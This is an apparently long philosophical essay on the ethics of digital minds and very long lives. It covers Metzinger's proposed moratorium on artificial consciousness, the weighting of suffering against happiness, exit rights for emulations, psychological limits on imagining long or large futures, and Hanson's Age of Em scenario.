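Metzinger wants a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it, because nobody can yet tell whether a machine is suffering. He thinks nobody should risk adding to the world's suffering without very good reasons, especially when the increase could be enormous and irreversible. Without a good theory of consciousness, or a theory of suffering that applies to any kind of hardware, nobody can calculate the risk. He would use the time to learn more, which could justify ending the ban early or extending it.

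In *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, Krzanowski (2024) replies that this argument contains a category mistake, like saying that the number two is blue. We know from experience that people suffer, but conscious machines are imaginary, and he sees no evidence that real ones would suffer as we do. He accepts the proposal as a general warning about uncontrolled AI development, but not as grounds for a ban.

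Krzanowski is right that the evidence is thin. But the case for caution requires only a realistic chance that some conscious machines would suffer, and people often take precautions against things that don't exist yet, such as an engineered virus. He also reads Metzinger as claiming that every conscious system suffers, but Metzinger's four conditions explicitly allow for conscious systems that can't suffer.

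A more serious worry is that the ban could stop research that would show how to prevent suffering. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) describes such research as dual-use because it might help irresponsible people build and mistreat conscious systems, but could also teach careful designers what causes pleasure and suffering in particular kinds of minds. Metzinger admits that the research we need might produce the first suffering machine. Researchers would then have harmed a subject before they knew they had one, a problem that *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (2026) traces to the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel.

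The ban's scope depends on what "knowingly" means. Consciousness might arise as a side effect of making AI systems more capable. If developers act knowingly whenever they are aware of this risk, the ban covers much of the industry and would be very hard to enforce. If it covers only deliberate attempts, consciousness could still arise by accident. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) defends the narrower ban as more feasible than one on AI research in general, and predicts that it wouldn't set off a race, because the benefits of conscious AI are unclear. That prediction is less convincing for emulations, since a dying person has a reason to want one.

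Dung (2023), in *How to deal with risks of AI suffering*, finds that some approaches to the problem are impractical and others assume more than we know. He favours combining expected-value calculations with deliberative decision-making. It might be sensible to deliberate about limits on how fast digital minds run, how many copies are made and how long they run. If an experiment runs ten copies for one day at human speed, and each copy is a single subject, it can contain at most ten days of suffering. If each copy turned out to hold several subjects, the maximum would be higher, but the suffering would still end within a day. If the copies were enjoying themselves, though, stopping them would deprive them of further enjoyment.

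### How much extra weight suffering deserves

Metzinger assumes that preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness, but he doesn't say how much more. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) personally estimates that bads such as suffering deserve about four to ten times the weight of goods such as happiness, allowing for uncertainty about which moral view is right. The strictest negative utilitarians give happiness no weight. Others think some suffering is so terrible that no amount of happiness elsewhere could make up for it.

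Suppose that a civilisation creates many minds that each live for a million years. In 99 percent of these lives every year is worth +1, and in the other 1 percent every year is worth −1. If each unit of suffering counts *k* times as much as a unit of happiness, the average value of a life is

0.99 × 1,000,000 − 0.01 × 1,000,000 × *k*

If 99 minds in every hundred are happy and one suffers, the prospect is good only if *k*, the weight given to suffering relative to happiness, is below 99. It is very good with a weight of ten, but someone who thinks suffering counts a hundred times as much as happiness has to reject it.

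The threshold would also be 99 if every life lasted a century. Making all the lives longer raises the stakes but doesn't turn a good prospect into a bad one. The threshold changes when the good lives and the bad ones differ in length. If the minds in bad lives can leave after 1,000 years, the second term shrinks to 0.01 × 1,000 × *k*, and the threshold rises to 99,000.

These thresholds hold only if a bad year is as bad as a good year is good. If the bad years were a hundred times as intense, the threshold without an exit would fall to 0.99, and the prospect would be bad even for someone who gave suffering no extra weight. The threshold also falls if happiness fades, as Bramble's view suggests it might. If misery stays as bad as ever but each happy year is worth 0.1 percent less than the last, a happy life never totals more than 1,000, and the threshold drops to about 0.1 without an exit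 and to 99 with one. Misery may fade as well, since people get used to some hardships, but it is hard to believe that the thousandth year of torment harms someone much less than the first.

The option to exit wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks no happiness can outweigh terrible suffering, because even a thousand terrible years are too many. That view also seems to count against having children, since some of them will certainly suffer terribly. Most people reject that conclusion, which is a reason to doubt the view. But they might accept a weaker objection, that the calculation weighs one mind's misery against another's happiness, even though the unlucky 1 percent get nothing in return.

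### Whether a mind could really leave

The exit option, meaning a mind's ability to end or suspend its own life, has to work for nearly everyone who needs it. If one in ten of the minds with bad lives can't leave, the threshold falls from 99,000 to about 980, because those minds account for almost all of the suffering.

Some minds might never want to end their lives, however bad those lives were. Metzinger describes an "existence bias" in humans, who will almost always choose to stay alive even when it isn't in their interest. He thinks that rational artificial minds could be free of it. But an emulation of a human brain would inherit it, and a company that earned money from each running mind would have a reason to strengthen the bias. Such a mind could be miserable for a million years without choosing to die, so operators couldn't conclude that their minds were happy just because none of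 them chose to.

Suffering can also take away the abilities a mind needs to end its own life. Pain holds a person's attention, and people with depression often lose control of their thoughts. Making death the default would partly solve this. Elina Makropulos would die unless she took another dose, and a digital mind could stop running at the end of each century unless it chose to renew. A mind too damaged to choose would then stop suffering. This wouldn't help a mind that was bound to renew, and it would end a few happy lives by accident.

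A digital mind that is free to delete itself may still be unable to end its life if someone keeps a backup. Suppose Mara, a digital mind in misery, deletes herself on Tuesday night and her operators load the copy they saved on Monday. She wakes just as miserable, doesn't remember deleting herself, and has to decide again. If she takes a day each time, the operators could keep her working for a thousand years by restoring her about 365,000 times. A real exit therefore requires deleting the stored copies too, and someone other than the operators has to check that they are gone.

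Running copies are a harder case, because one may be miserable while another is happy, and the miserable one has no obvious right to end the other's life. If each copy can choose to end only its own life, that choice limits how long each copy suffers but not how many copies suffer. A thousand copies that each suffer for 1,000 years before ending their lives add up to a million years of suffering, as much as one mind would endure if it stayed miserable for that long.

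Metzinger distinguishes risks that people accept from risks they impose on beings who might refuse them, and he puts future conscious machines in the second group. A designer might still claim to have consented on the machine's behalf. Parents also impose life on their children, but a child's worst possible life lasts about a century, and parents can't choose their child's desires. Designers could create a mind that approves of whatever they have planned for it, and that approval wouldn't show that the plan was fair.

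The original, biological Mara is in a better position to consent, since she expects to wake up as the emulation. She can speak with some authority about the emulation's first few decades. But if Parfit is right that our connections to our distant future selves weaken, the consent she signed at forty counts for little half a million years later, and whoever is living that life by then should be able to withdraw from it.

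Deletion can also be too easy. Suppose that in any year a happy mind has a one-in-10,000 chance of a black mood in which it would delete itself. If deletion is instant, its average lifespan falls from a million years to about 10,000, and the civilisation loses 99 percent of its happiness. A waiting period would prevent most of these deaths if the moods usually pass within months, but it has to be measured in the mind's subjective time. For a suffering mind that runs at 1,000 times human speed, waiting a calendar year would mean 1,000 more years of suffering, and a human doctor who took a day to review the request would keep it waiting for nearly three years.

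Suspension is less drastic than dying, because a suspended mind feels nothing and somebody can wake it if its troubles turn out to be curable. But the mind has to trust whoever keeps its file, who might wake it into something worse. If leaving were easy, owners could also make an old mind's life unpleasant until it left, and then reuse its hardware. A mind that could move to someone else's servers could escape its owner without dying.

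### Whether a society should keep its options open

Societies can also get stuck in bad arrangements. In human history, the deaths of rulers have ended many of them. A society whose rulers don't die needs other ways to correct its mistakes. Being able to revise its arrangements lets a society escape a bad situation, roughly as an exit lets a mind escape a bad life.

MacAskill thinks we should act as if we had almost no idea what the best futures look like, so committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines as a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody can yet describe that future. *Viatopia* compares this stage to the higher ground that lost adventurers head for before they know where to go. Forethought objects to choosing an ideal society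 now and aiming for it, because past utopias have often looked dystopian to later generations. It also objects to solving the most urgent problems one at a time, because that gives no way to set priorities when many huge problems arrive together. A viatopia would keep a wide variety of futures possible, and might have plenty of wealth and knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe, and ways of deliberating that let better ideas win over time.

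Keeping options open is still bad for anyone who is living badly in the meantime. A century of reflection would last 100,000 subjective years for a mind running at 1,000 times human speed. A society would therefore do better to think about how digital minds should live before it makes many of them, which is an argument for something like Metzinger's moratorium. That delay would harm people who die during it and would have chosen to continue as emulations.

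If a society can revise every arrangement, it can also repeal a ban on torturing digital minds. Suppose it has a 1 percent chance of repealing the ban in any century, and a 50 percent chance of restoring it in each century after that. Digital minds then go without protection about 2 percent of the time, or roughly 20,000 years in every million. If the people who repeal the ban can also prevent anyone from restoring it, the protection lasts about 10,000 years on average and never returns.

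Making the ban permanent would itself be a form of lock-in, because one generation would decide for all the later ones. Forethought's provisional list of what a viatopia needs contains the same tension. It includes preserving a wide variety of futures, but also enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the structures that preserve them.

Permanent protection would be easier to defend if we knew whom to protect and from what. If European lawmakers in 1700 had drawn up a permanent list of who could be wronged by cruelty, they would probably have left out enslaved people and animals. A ban written today might miss kinds of suffering that nobody has imagined, or forbid something that later minds value, as runners value a painful race. Lawmakers could let later generations extend the protections but never reduce them. Those generations could then correct omissions, but if they protected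 billions of unfeeling machines in the mistaken belief that the machines could suffer, they could never withdraw that protection.

It seems safer to make permanent only the few rules that later generations would need in order to correct mistakes. These might include each mind's right to leave, a ban on restoring a mind that has left, and a rule that nobody may make cruelty irreversible. Details such as the length of the waiting period could stay open to change, since the first version will probably be wrong for some minds.

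## How well can people imagine such a life?

Anyone writing such rules, or helping Mara decide whether to renew for another century, needs some idea of what a very long life would be like. Nobody has lived one, so people rely on imagination. Several philosophers who have argued about such lives admit that it is a poor guide.

### Temperament or evidence

Williams was sure that everyone would eventually become bored. Thomas Nagel replied that he couldn't imagine ever becoming bored with life, and asked whether Williams was simply more easily bored. Greene quotes this exchange and A. W. Moore's diagnosis that people side with Nagel or Williams according to their temperament more than their evidence. Mikel Burley complains that the arguments on both sides demand a lot of the imagination and perhaps rely on it too much. Larry Temkin says that his own views come from speculation, not experience,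 and that readers should take anything he or anyone else writes on the subject with "a large grain of salt".

If Moore is right, polling more philosophers would mainly show how easily philosophers get bored. Evidence about temperament has some use to someone deciding about her own life, since her temperament affects how that life would go. But it is a bad basis for judging a civilisation with minds of every temperament, including some that engineers chose.

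Philosophers also picture very different beings. Richard Taylor imagined an eternal being who spends ages building a temple and then faces only infinite boredom, apparently without thinking of starting another. Scheffler thought it an open question whether immortals would still feel pleasure and pain. Greene says this makes sense only if a brain that lasted forever would have to work in a drastically different way from ours. So when Williams and Nagel disagree, each may be accurately describing what he imagined, but they may have imagined different things.

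### Rating a whole life

*End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (Diener, Wirtz and Oishi, 2001) reports three psychology studies in which participants read about lives that differed in length and in how they ended, then rated them. LitCharts' study guide to *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, describes one set of stories, about a woman named Jen. She never married or had children, was extremely happy all her life, and died instantly and painlessly in a car crash. Some participants read that she died at 30, and others that she died at 60. In further versions she lived five years longer, and those years were pleasant but less so than the earlier ones.

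When asked how much happiness Jen experienced in total, participants gave much the same answer whether she died at 30 or at 60. Their answers were substantially lower when the story included the five extra pleasant years. Yet if a very happy year counts for 10 and a merely pleasant one for 5, Jen's happiness totals 300 if she dies at 30, 325 if she dies at 35 after the extra years, and 600 if she dies at 60.

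Diener and his co-authors call this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died at 24. They also found the reverse effect for terrible lives, which they named after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, the novelist who survived the Soviet labour camps. Participants thought a terrible life was more desirable if it continued for some moderately bad years than if it ended abruptly. Moderate years had less effect in the middle of a life than at the end.

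Kahneman had found the same pattern in people's memories of short films, painful medical procedures and loud noises. People mostly remember such an episode by its most intense moment and its last one. Its length makes surprisingly little difference, an effect psychologists call duration neglect. If people judge very long lives in the same way, they will hardly distinguish a thousand good years from a million. They might also rate Mara's life lower because its final century was merely pleasant, even though that century is only 0.01 percent of a million-year life.

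The result might not extend that far, for several reasons. Each participant read about only one age, so nobody had to say that dying at 30 was as good as dying at 60. Most people choosing between the two for themselves would not be indifferent. Some participants may also have taken "total happiness" to mean how happy Jen was on the whole. Finally, giving extra weight to the end of a life isn't always a mistake. Fletcher defends doing so, and on his view five less happy years at the end could make a life less good for the person who lives it. Those years couldn't reduce the total happiness in the life, so his view could justify the ratings of desirability but not the answers about the total.

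People rating a life sometimes seem to judge how the story turned out. In *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives* (2009), 68 participants rated life stories on scales from 0 to 100. Events after a character's death changed even their ratings of how happy the life had been, though such events can't change how happy the character felt. Participants also gave similar ratings whether the question was about a good life for themselves or a good life in general, with an average correlation of 0.78. People may therefore fail to distinguish between questions that matter a great deal for digital minds, such as whether a life goes well for the one living it and whether it is admirable to look back on.

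Other people seem to neglect duration because of what they expect the extra years to contain. *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states* reports interviews with Australian adults who chose between lives of different lengths and in different states of health. Some cared little whether they lived 15 or 18 more years, and some explained that they would be old by then and probably ill. In *A qualitative study to understand public views on the relative value of health gains*, a 27-year-old man thought it was more important to extend a four-year-old's life than a 40-year-old's, because the child still had so many stages to go through, such as learning to tie shoelaces.

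These are sensible ways to think about human lives, but they are misleading about a mind that never ages. Someone who hears that Mara will live another ten thousand years may picture ten thousand years of being 85. Telling him she won't age might not be enough, because he has spent his life around people who do. Picturing old age doesn't explain why participants ignored Jen's extra thirty years, though, since the story said she was extremely happy throughout.

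### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

A future of digital minds may be large as well as long, and people's reactions often don't grow in proportion to size. In 1991, William Desvousges and colleagues asked 1,205 shoppers at two malls in Georgia how much their households would pay, through higher prices, to cover ponds of waste oil with nets so that migrating waterfowl would stop dying in them. About a third of the shoppers read that the nets would save 2,000 birds, about a third read 20,000, and the rest read 200,000.

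Carson (1997) reports and reanalyses the results in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*. He also reanalyses a smaller study by David Schkade and John Payne, in which 87 people thought aloud as they answered the same questionnaire.

| Birds saved | Mall survey, mean | Mall survey, median | Think-aloud study, mean | Think-aloud mean without the six highest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
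| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | $84 | $38 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | $62 | $45 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | $122 | $61 |

In the mall survey, people said they would pay hardly any more to save a hundred times as many birds. Economists call this scope insensitivity. Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch think people asked such questions are buying the satisfaction of giving to a good cause, and will pay about the same for that satisfaction however large the cause is.

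Carson, who designs such surveys himself, thinks they often go wrong because the questions are poor. The questionnaire described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, and someone thinking in percentages might reasonably have seen little difference. Misunderstandings were also common in early trials. Several participants worried that children might fall into the ponds, so they were partly putting a price on children's safety. The researchers had to add that the ponds were in remote places.

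A few enormous answers also hid a trend in the think-aloud study, where the average rises with each step once the six highest answers are removed. Carson still concedes that the mall survey probably counts as evidence of insensitivity. He more strongly disputes Kahneman's famous claim that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more to protect the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than to protect those in one small area. The figures Carson read off Kahneman's own graph differ by about 50 percent. By his count, critics of these surveys had also overlooked more than 30 other tests that used separate groups of people.

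Letting people compare the options doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Internal and external scope in willingness-to-pay estimates for threatened and endangered wildlife* (1999) reports a survey in which some groups valued either a set of species or only part of it, while other people valued both. The groups that valued only one would pay significantly more for the full set than for the part. The people who valued both would not, which surprised the researchers.

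People do seem to respond to size, but much too weakly by the standard of anyone who adds up value. Even with the six highest answers removed, a hundredfold increase in birds raised the average payment by only 60 percent. Household budgets explain some of this, since nobody who would pay $80 for 2,000 birds can be expected to pay $8,000 for 200,000. But someone comparing a future of a million minds with one of ten billion pays nothing for either, so her budget can't explain it if they seem about equally good to her. A better defence would be that she rejects adding up value, or that the second future isn't 10,000 times as good. We can't tell from the bird surveys whether she has reasons of that kind or simply pictured a crowd both times.

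### Predicting one's own feelings

People who imagine a million-year life are usually trying to predict how they would feel in it. Psychologists call this affective forecasting. In a 1998 study, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after their university decided whether to give them tenure, a permanent post. They expected that being refused would make them much less happy for years. But former assistant professors who had been refused tenure were about as happy as those who had got it. Gilbert's explanation was that people underestimate how well they will adapt to bad events.

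Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that the questions in many such studies exaggerate the error. People who predict how they will feel after losing a job or an election tend to think about their feelings about that event. Researchers later ask them how they feel in general, when they may be thinking about something else. Levine and colleagues found that people predicted the strength of their feelings considerably better when both questions were about the event. Gilbert and his colleague Timothy Wilson rejected this criticism, so the usual size of the error is uncertain.

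The tenure study has two opposing implications for long lives. If people adapt to loss better than they expect, Mara may cope with outliving her friends better than she fears. But if she adapts to good things too, her delight in an endless garden may fade faster than she expects, which is close to what Williams predicted. The study covers only a few years in the lives of humans, who can ask older colleagues what happened to them. An emulation might adapt as humans do, at least at first. An AI system might not adapt at all, or its designers might let it adapt only to bad events.

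People also underestimate how much they will change. Jordi Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 people between the ages of 18 and 68. At every age, people reported changing more in the past ten years than they expected to in the next ten. In one study, people said they would pay about $129 on average to see their current favourite band perform in ten years, but only about $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform this week. Part of the gap may come from people exaggerating how much they have changed. But if Mara misjudges her tastes over ten years, she is unlikely to predict them over ten thousand. When she asks whether she would be bored in the hundredth century, she will probably imagine her present self there, with her present friends and opinions.

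### Experiences nobody has had yet

L. A. Paul thinks the difficulty is deeper than bad forecasting. *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses experiences that people can't grasp beforehand and that change what they care about, such as having a first child or becoming a vampire. Suppose you try to decide whether to become a vampire by imagining that life and comparing its value with the value of staying human. You can't assign a value to life as a vampire, because you can't know what it is like without becoming one. You also don't know whether to use your current preferences or the ones you would have afterwards. Paul concludes that you can't choose rationally in this way, however carefully you think. You could still choose on other grounds, such as whether you want to discover who you would become.

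Living for a million years fits Paul's description at least as well as having a child does. It also raises a problem that prospective parents don't face, since they can talk to millions of people who have children. Several of Paul's critics think that such testimony is often enough. You can know that most people who share your tastes enjoy durian without knowing what it tastes like. Richard Pettigrew has argued that you can treat the value of an unfamiliar experience as one more thing you are uncertain about. If you think there is a 70 percent chance that the new life would be worth 100 to you and a 30 percent chance that it would be worth −50, its expected value is 55. This answers the formal part of Paul's argument, but you still have to estimate the probabilities, and no one has any experience of a million-year life to base them on.

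Testimony would become available gradually. If some minds had already lived for a thousand years, Mara could ask them about it when she was one hundred. But the miserable ones may have deleted themselves, so she would hear only from the contented. Owners might have edited others to be cheerful. Testimony can also reflect preferences that the listener doesn't share. A vampire who says he has never been happier gives good evidence that vampires like being vampires, but he doesn't show that you should want to become one.

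Small steps would help more, because Mara never has to choose a million years at once. She could agree at one hundred to live to two hundred, then to four hundred, using everything she had learned so far each time. If she kept doubling her age, she would pass a million years at her fourteenth decision. Each time, she would have to predict only as much life as she had already lived, which is roughly what a person of forty does when she plans for old age. But she could still change so slowly that every step seemed fine, even though the first Mara would have hated the result. Small steps also can't help people who must decide now whether to build such minds, since the first step requires that one exists.

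### Numbers too large to feel

Some philosophers conclude from this that we should stop relying on our intuitions about huge numbers. John Broome argues in *Weighing Lives* (2004) that nobody, not even a good philosopher, has an intuitive grasp of tens of billions of people, and that we shouldn't expect such intuitions to reveal the truth. Michael Huemer makes a similar case in *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008), which accepts Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. He observes that most people would be hardly more enthusiastic about a billion years of some pleasure than about a million, although a billion is a thousand times as long. He adds that people are bad at seeing how very small amounts add up. A penny a day for a million years comes to about $3.65 million, which is more than many people would guess.

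Nobody can imagine the 77,000 years of mild pleasure that the oyster would need to overtake Haydn. A reader who tries is probably picturing something more like a long, dull afternoon and comparing that with a lifetime of composing. This is a problem for anyone who is sure that Haydn's life is better, however long the oyster lives.

But if we distrusted every intuition, we would have nothing left to judge with. The claim that each equally pleasant year adds an equal amount of value also rests on intuition. Someone who dismisses the reaction to the oyster but keeps that claim has to explain why addition, which people learned on small quantities, should still be reliable for valuing lives a thousand times longer than any human's. Distrust of large numbers also applies equally to enthusiasts, since a person thrilled by the thought of a million happy years grasps that number no better than a person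 depressed by it.

Broome and Huemer distrust only intuitions about large numbers, so they can still reason from intuitions about small cases. The oyster case can be shrunk to a length of time people can imagine. If a year of Haydn's life is worth a thousand years of the oyster's, then an hour at his desk is worth about six weeks of floating drunk in a warm bath. A composer who would rather have the hour might just think the rate is too low, and that the hour is worth a year in the bath, or ten years. If she accepts any such rate and agrees that value adds up over time, a long enough oyster life will be better than Haydn's. If she says that no length of time in the bath would be worth the hour, she agrees with Parfit about the Century of Ecstasy, and her judgment doesn't come from failing to grasp a large number.

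Imagining a shorter version of the case is a good way to test whether goods add up. But it can't entirely replace judgments about long lives, because some of what matters about them appears only at full length. A very long life might exhaust someone's character or turn her into a different person, which six weeks in a bath won't do.

### Why descriptions of utopia put people off

Even an accurate description of a good future might sound bad. Karnofsky suggests several reasons why people tend to dislike the utopias they read about. Merely describing a utopia makes it "sound top-down and centralized", as if somebody had decided how everyone must live. He also thinks utopias sound dull, because a world without serious conflict gives a writer little to write about. They sound uniform, because it is hard to describe thousands of different ways of life, and alien, because they change so many familiar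 things at once.

Readers may then blame the future for faults in the description. "She gardened for a million years" sounds dreadful, but "he went to the office for forty years" doesn't sound much better, and it leaves out the man's marriage, his jokes and the summer he learned to sail. This is a reason to discount initial revulsion at a short account of Mara's life, but not to ignore every objection. A reader who finds a digital utopia too centralised may have noticed a real problem, since somebody has to own the servers.

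The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has nearly the opposite worry. He thinks most described utopias are far too small and familiar, though he doesn't much mind if they are unappealing. People imagine the present with its problems removed and more of its best parts. Carlsmith borrows a comparison from Bostrom, in which the great apes debate whether to evolve into humans and list plenty of bananas among the advantages. The apes are right that humans have plenty of bananas, but they miss almost everything that makes a human life worth having.

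By that standard, Greene's professor has a familiar life, since only its length is new. This doesn't damage Greene's argument, which needs only one example of a desirable long life, but the professor's life is a poor estimate of how good such lives could be. The same is true of common-sense utopia, whose people are recognisably like us.

Carlsmith admits that someone who says only that the future will be wonderful beyond our understanding avoids the apes' mistake but gives listeners nothing to want. His solution is to start from the best moments people have had, such as moments of love or beauty that seemed more vivid than ordinary life, and imagine going much further in that direction. He thinks such moments come close to proving that life can be far better than it usually is, but he allows that he could be wrong if human values turn out to be too narrow for us to care about anything so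 different.

His method probably works better for judging how good an experience could be than for judging how long anyone would want it to last. The best moments of a life are short, and people know them mainly from memory, which preserves the peak but not the duration. Someone who remembers an evening of perfect happiness has good evidence that such evenings are possible, but almost none about what the ten-thousandth in a row would be like.

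## What does a worked-out scenario show that a short imagined case does not?

Someone trying to picture Mara's ten-thousandth perfect evening can draw on little besides their own memories. They could instead work out where Mara would live, who would pay for her electricity and what she would do all day, and only then ask whether the result is good. The economist Robin Hanson has done this in the most detail, in *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumes that emulations, which he calls "ems", are cheap to make, and derives a whole society from that assumption.

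### One assumption, then ordinary science

Hanson applies results that most experts in a field accept, one at a time, first from physics and engineering, then from economics, and finally from sociology and psychology. Where theory doesn't settle a number, he picks either the most likely value or a simple one that makes the next step easier. He assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He also assumes that engineers can copy an emulation or change its speed, but can make only small changes to its mind because they don't understand the brain well enough.

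He describes this society after it has settled down because the upheaval before that would be harder to analyse. He told Andy Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, that theorists usually work this way, like someone looking for lost keys under the lamppost. He gives the forecast less than one chance in a thousand of being completely accurate. But if his main assumptions hold, he expects his analysis to be useful for at least 30 percent of future situations, according to a passage Scott Alexander quotes in his Slate Star Codex review of the book.

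Hanson says he almost never combines several uncertain details to reach a further conclusion, so a reader can reject his account of how emulations would swear and still accept his account of what they would earn.

### From cheap copies to subsistence wages

Suppose it costs $1 to run a mind for an hour, including hardware, energy and cooling, and an hour of a good programmer's work is worth $50 to a firm. Human programmers can charge close to $50 because there are few of them. But a firm that can copy a programmer will keep adding copies as long as each one brings in more than $1 an hour. Its rivals will do the same, and the more programmers there are, the less another hour of programming is worth. Wages fall until they are close to $1.

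Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of running the mind once about 1,000 scanned humans are competing for jobs and engineers have found about 1,000 useful tweaks. It makes little difference if most people refuse to work on these terms, because copies of one able and willing person can fill every post in her profession. Hanson therefore expects most emulations to be copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to the work. They would be workaholics who love their jobs and are as capable as Olympic medallists.

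The same copying makes the population enormous. Hanson uses a doubling time of one month for the economy, partly because today's factories can produce their own mass in machines in one to three months. If the population grew as fast, a million emulations would become a trillion in 20 months. Hanson's colleague, the economist Bryan Caplan, objects at Econlib that hundreds of bottlenecks, including ones as simple as zoning, would prevent growth on this scale. Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the same argument would have ruled out the jump in growth from farming to industry.

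Caplan may well be right about the speed, but wages would still fall in a slower economy if firms could add workers faster than demand for their work grew. A law against copying would be a better way to keep wages from falling. Hanson accepts that such a law could work, but thinks it would take strong global coordination and a lot of surveillance. Since he assumes light regulation, he hasn't shown that people would fail to pass one.

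Emulations on subsistence wages would live in spectacular virtual surroundings, without hunger, cold, dirt or disease, but they would work perhaps 12 hours a day to pay for the hardware that runs them. Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016) suggests that one could just as well call them rich people with high living expenses. Either way, they would lack free time. Someone who pictures digital life as endless leisure has probably overlooked the need to pay for it.

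### How long these minds live

Most of the minds running at any moment would last only hours. Hanson calls them spurs, copies that split off to do one task and then end or retire. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* also gives their lifespan as a few hours. Spurs cost half or a third as much as workers who carry on, but nobody learns anything from what they do. In one case Fitch discusses, a plumber makes a hundred spurs for the day's jobs, and only the one that had the most constructive day continues. Hanson thinks the plumber would ask "Do I want to remember this?" where we would ask "Should I die?"

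Emulations that continue for longer eventually lose flexibility. Hanson argues that brains, like other complex adaptive systems, become harder to change as they adjust to particular surroundings, even though an emulation's hardware doesn't wear out its mind. The book's *Introduction* and opening chapters put the age of peak productivity between 50 years and a few centuries of subjective time, while the MIT interview gives a useful career of perhaps one century. After that, younger minds do the work better, and some could be earlier copies of the same person.

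Nobody has studied a brain with 200 years of experience, so these figures are guesses. Hanson sees something similar in software, which becomes more fragile as programmers keep modifying it. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2015) calls this "Hanson's law of computing", but presents it as a conjecture and asks whether an artificial intelligence would age in the same way. Hanson's claim is about competing for work, so an inflexible emulation might still enjoy her garden. But if she also found it harder to take up new interests, she might within centuries reach the state Williams feared, even with perfect backups.

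When emulations can no longer compete, they can retire to a slower speed. Running costs are roughly proportional to speed, from a million times faster than a human to a million times slower, so slow retirement is very cheap. In his review, Alexander imagines an emulation with $10 in savings when a year at human speed costs $100. If she slows to a thousandth of human speed, she will experience one week about every 19 years, but she will need just 10 cents a year, which her savings can earn indefinitely in a bond paying 1 percent.

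In the meantime, a war or revolution could destroy the servers she runs on, so Hanson expects the lifespans of slow retirees to depend mainly on how stable the civilisation is. He compares these retirees to ghosts, because they would know little about current events, have little influence and be dull to talk to. Working emulations would fear becoming like them. Alexander also describes a harsher pension scheme in which thousands of copies pool their savings, and on retirement day all but one randomly chosen copy disappear.

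### Whether this world would be good

In *Choices*, the chapter on evaluation, Hanson says that whether the era is good depends on the criteria used to judge it. The era has no value either way to someone who cares only about the near future. Someone who cares mainly about the very distant future should judge the era by what it leads to, which Hanson leaves aside.

Hanson then considers the standards most people seem to use, citing a 2013 study by Bain and colleagues in which people evaluated possible societies in 2050. They cared mainly about how warm and moral people would be, and little about pleasure, wealth, freedom or disease. Hanson suspects they answered this way partly to show respect for moral norms. He thinks the world of emulations does well by this standard, because he expects its older, carefully selected workers to be more agreeable and trusting than we are, and to lie less.

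He says it also does well by the utilitarian standard of how many creatures find their lives worth living, since there would be so many emulations and productive people tend to be happier. On his blog Overcoming Bias, he challenges critics who say that emulations would have a lower quality of life than we do. Unless they care about average quality, he argues, they have to claim that such lives aren't worth living at all. If emulations live about as well as most humans in history did, that claim would imply that most human lives weren't worth living either.

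This is a good reply to someone who calls the lives worthless, but other views in population ethics lead to different conclusions. Suppose a good year of life is worth one unit, and adding a life improves the world only if that life is worth more than 150 units. An eight-hour spur is worth about a thousandth of a unit, so if each spur counts as a separate life, a trillion happy spurs make the world worse by nearly 150 trillion units. That penalty disappears if the spurs count as parts of longer lives.

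Caplan asked Hanson to rate three futures from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise). As Econlib (2016) reports, Hanson gave 2 to a future in which humans never develop AI and go extinct naturally, 5 to one that reaches the age of emulations, and 4.9 to one that reaches that age but in which biological humans go extinct a year later. He stressed that he presents himself in the book as "an expert on facts, not on values", so his ratings shouldn't affect what anyone thinks of its quality.

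Caplan was horrified that Hanson treated human extinction as a minor loss. Hanson answered that losing 0.1 would be a huge harm because the total value of the future is huge. But by his ratings, that harm is a thirtieth of the world's gain in going from 2 to 5. People who would die in that year have good reason to object, even if they accept his whole forecast.

Facts and values are harder to separate when Hanson predicts that most emulations would think it good to be an emulation. Employers would have copied them partly because they were content with this sort of life, so their approval doesn't show that the arrangement is fair. But their approval still matters, because a woman who already loved her work before she was scanned isn't in the same position as a mind that engineers have edited to feel content.

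### Questions that the detail raises

In Hanson's scenario, nearly all emulations come from about a thousand people, so hardly anyone would wake up in a computer and carry on with their life, as a reader might imagine when asked "Would you like to be an emulation?" The reader should instead ask whether the life would suit the emulations who do exist, and whether something valuable is lost when almost every other kind of person disappears from the working population.

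Even if employers did choose the reader, she would probably imagine herself as the copy that carries on. In the plumber's case, 99 of the 100 copies that start work in the morning don't continue as the plumber after that day. If Parfit is right about what matters in survival, a copy deleted at the end of the day may lose little more than that day's memories, because someone almost exactly like it goes on. But if each copy has its own future to lose, it loses far more. The reader's answer should depend on which view she accepts, but the question she was asked doesn't mention copies.

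Memories would also be a poor guide to how these minds spend their time. Alexander describes an emulation who takes every day off. Each morning her employer makes a thousand copies of her, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holiday and starts work cheerfully, yet there are a thousand days of work for each day of holiday. The copies would probably say their lives had gone well if asked. But someone adding up how good each moment is would have to assess the work, which none of the copies remembers from earlier days.

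Hanson also expects people to deal with depression or heartbreak by restoring a version of the emulation from before the trouble started. If Mara had been unhappy for six months, she would lose everything she had learned and every friend she had made in that time. It isn't clear whether her doctors would have treated her or replaced her.

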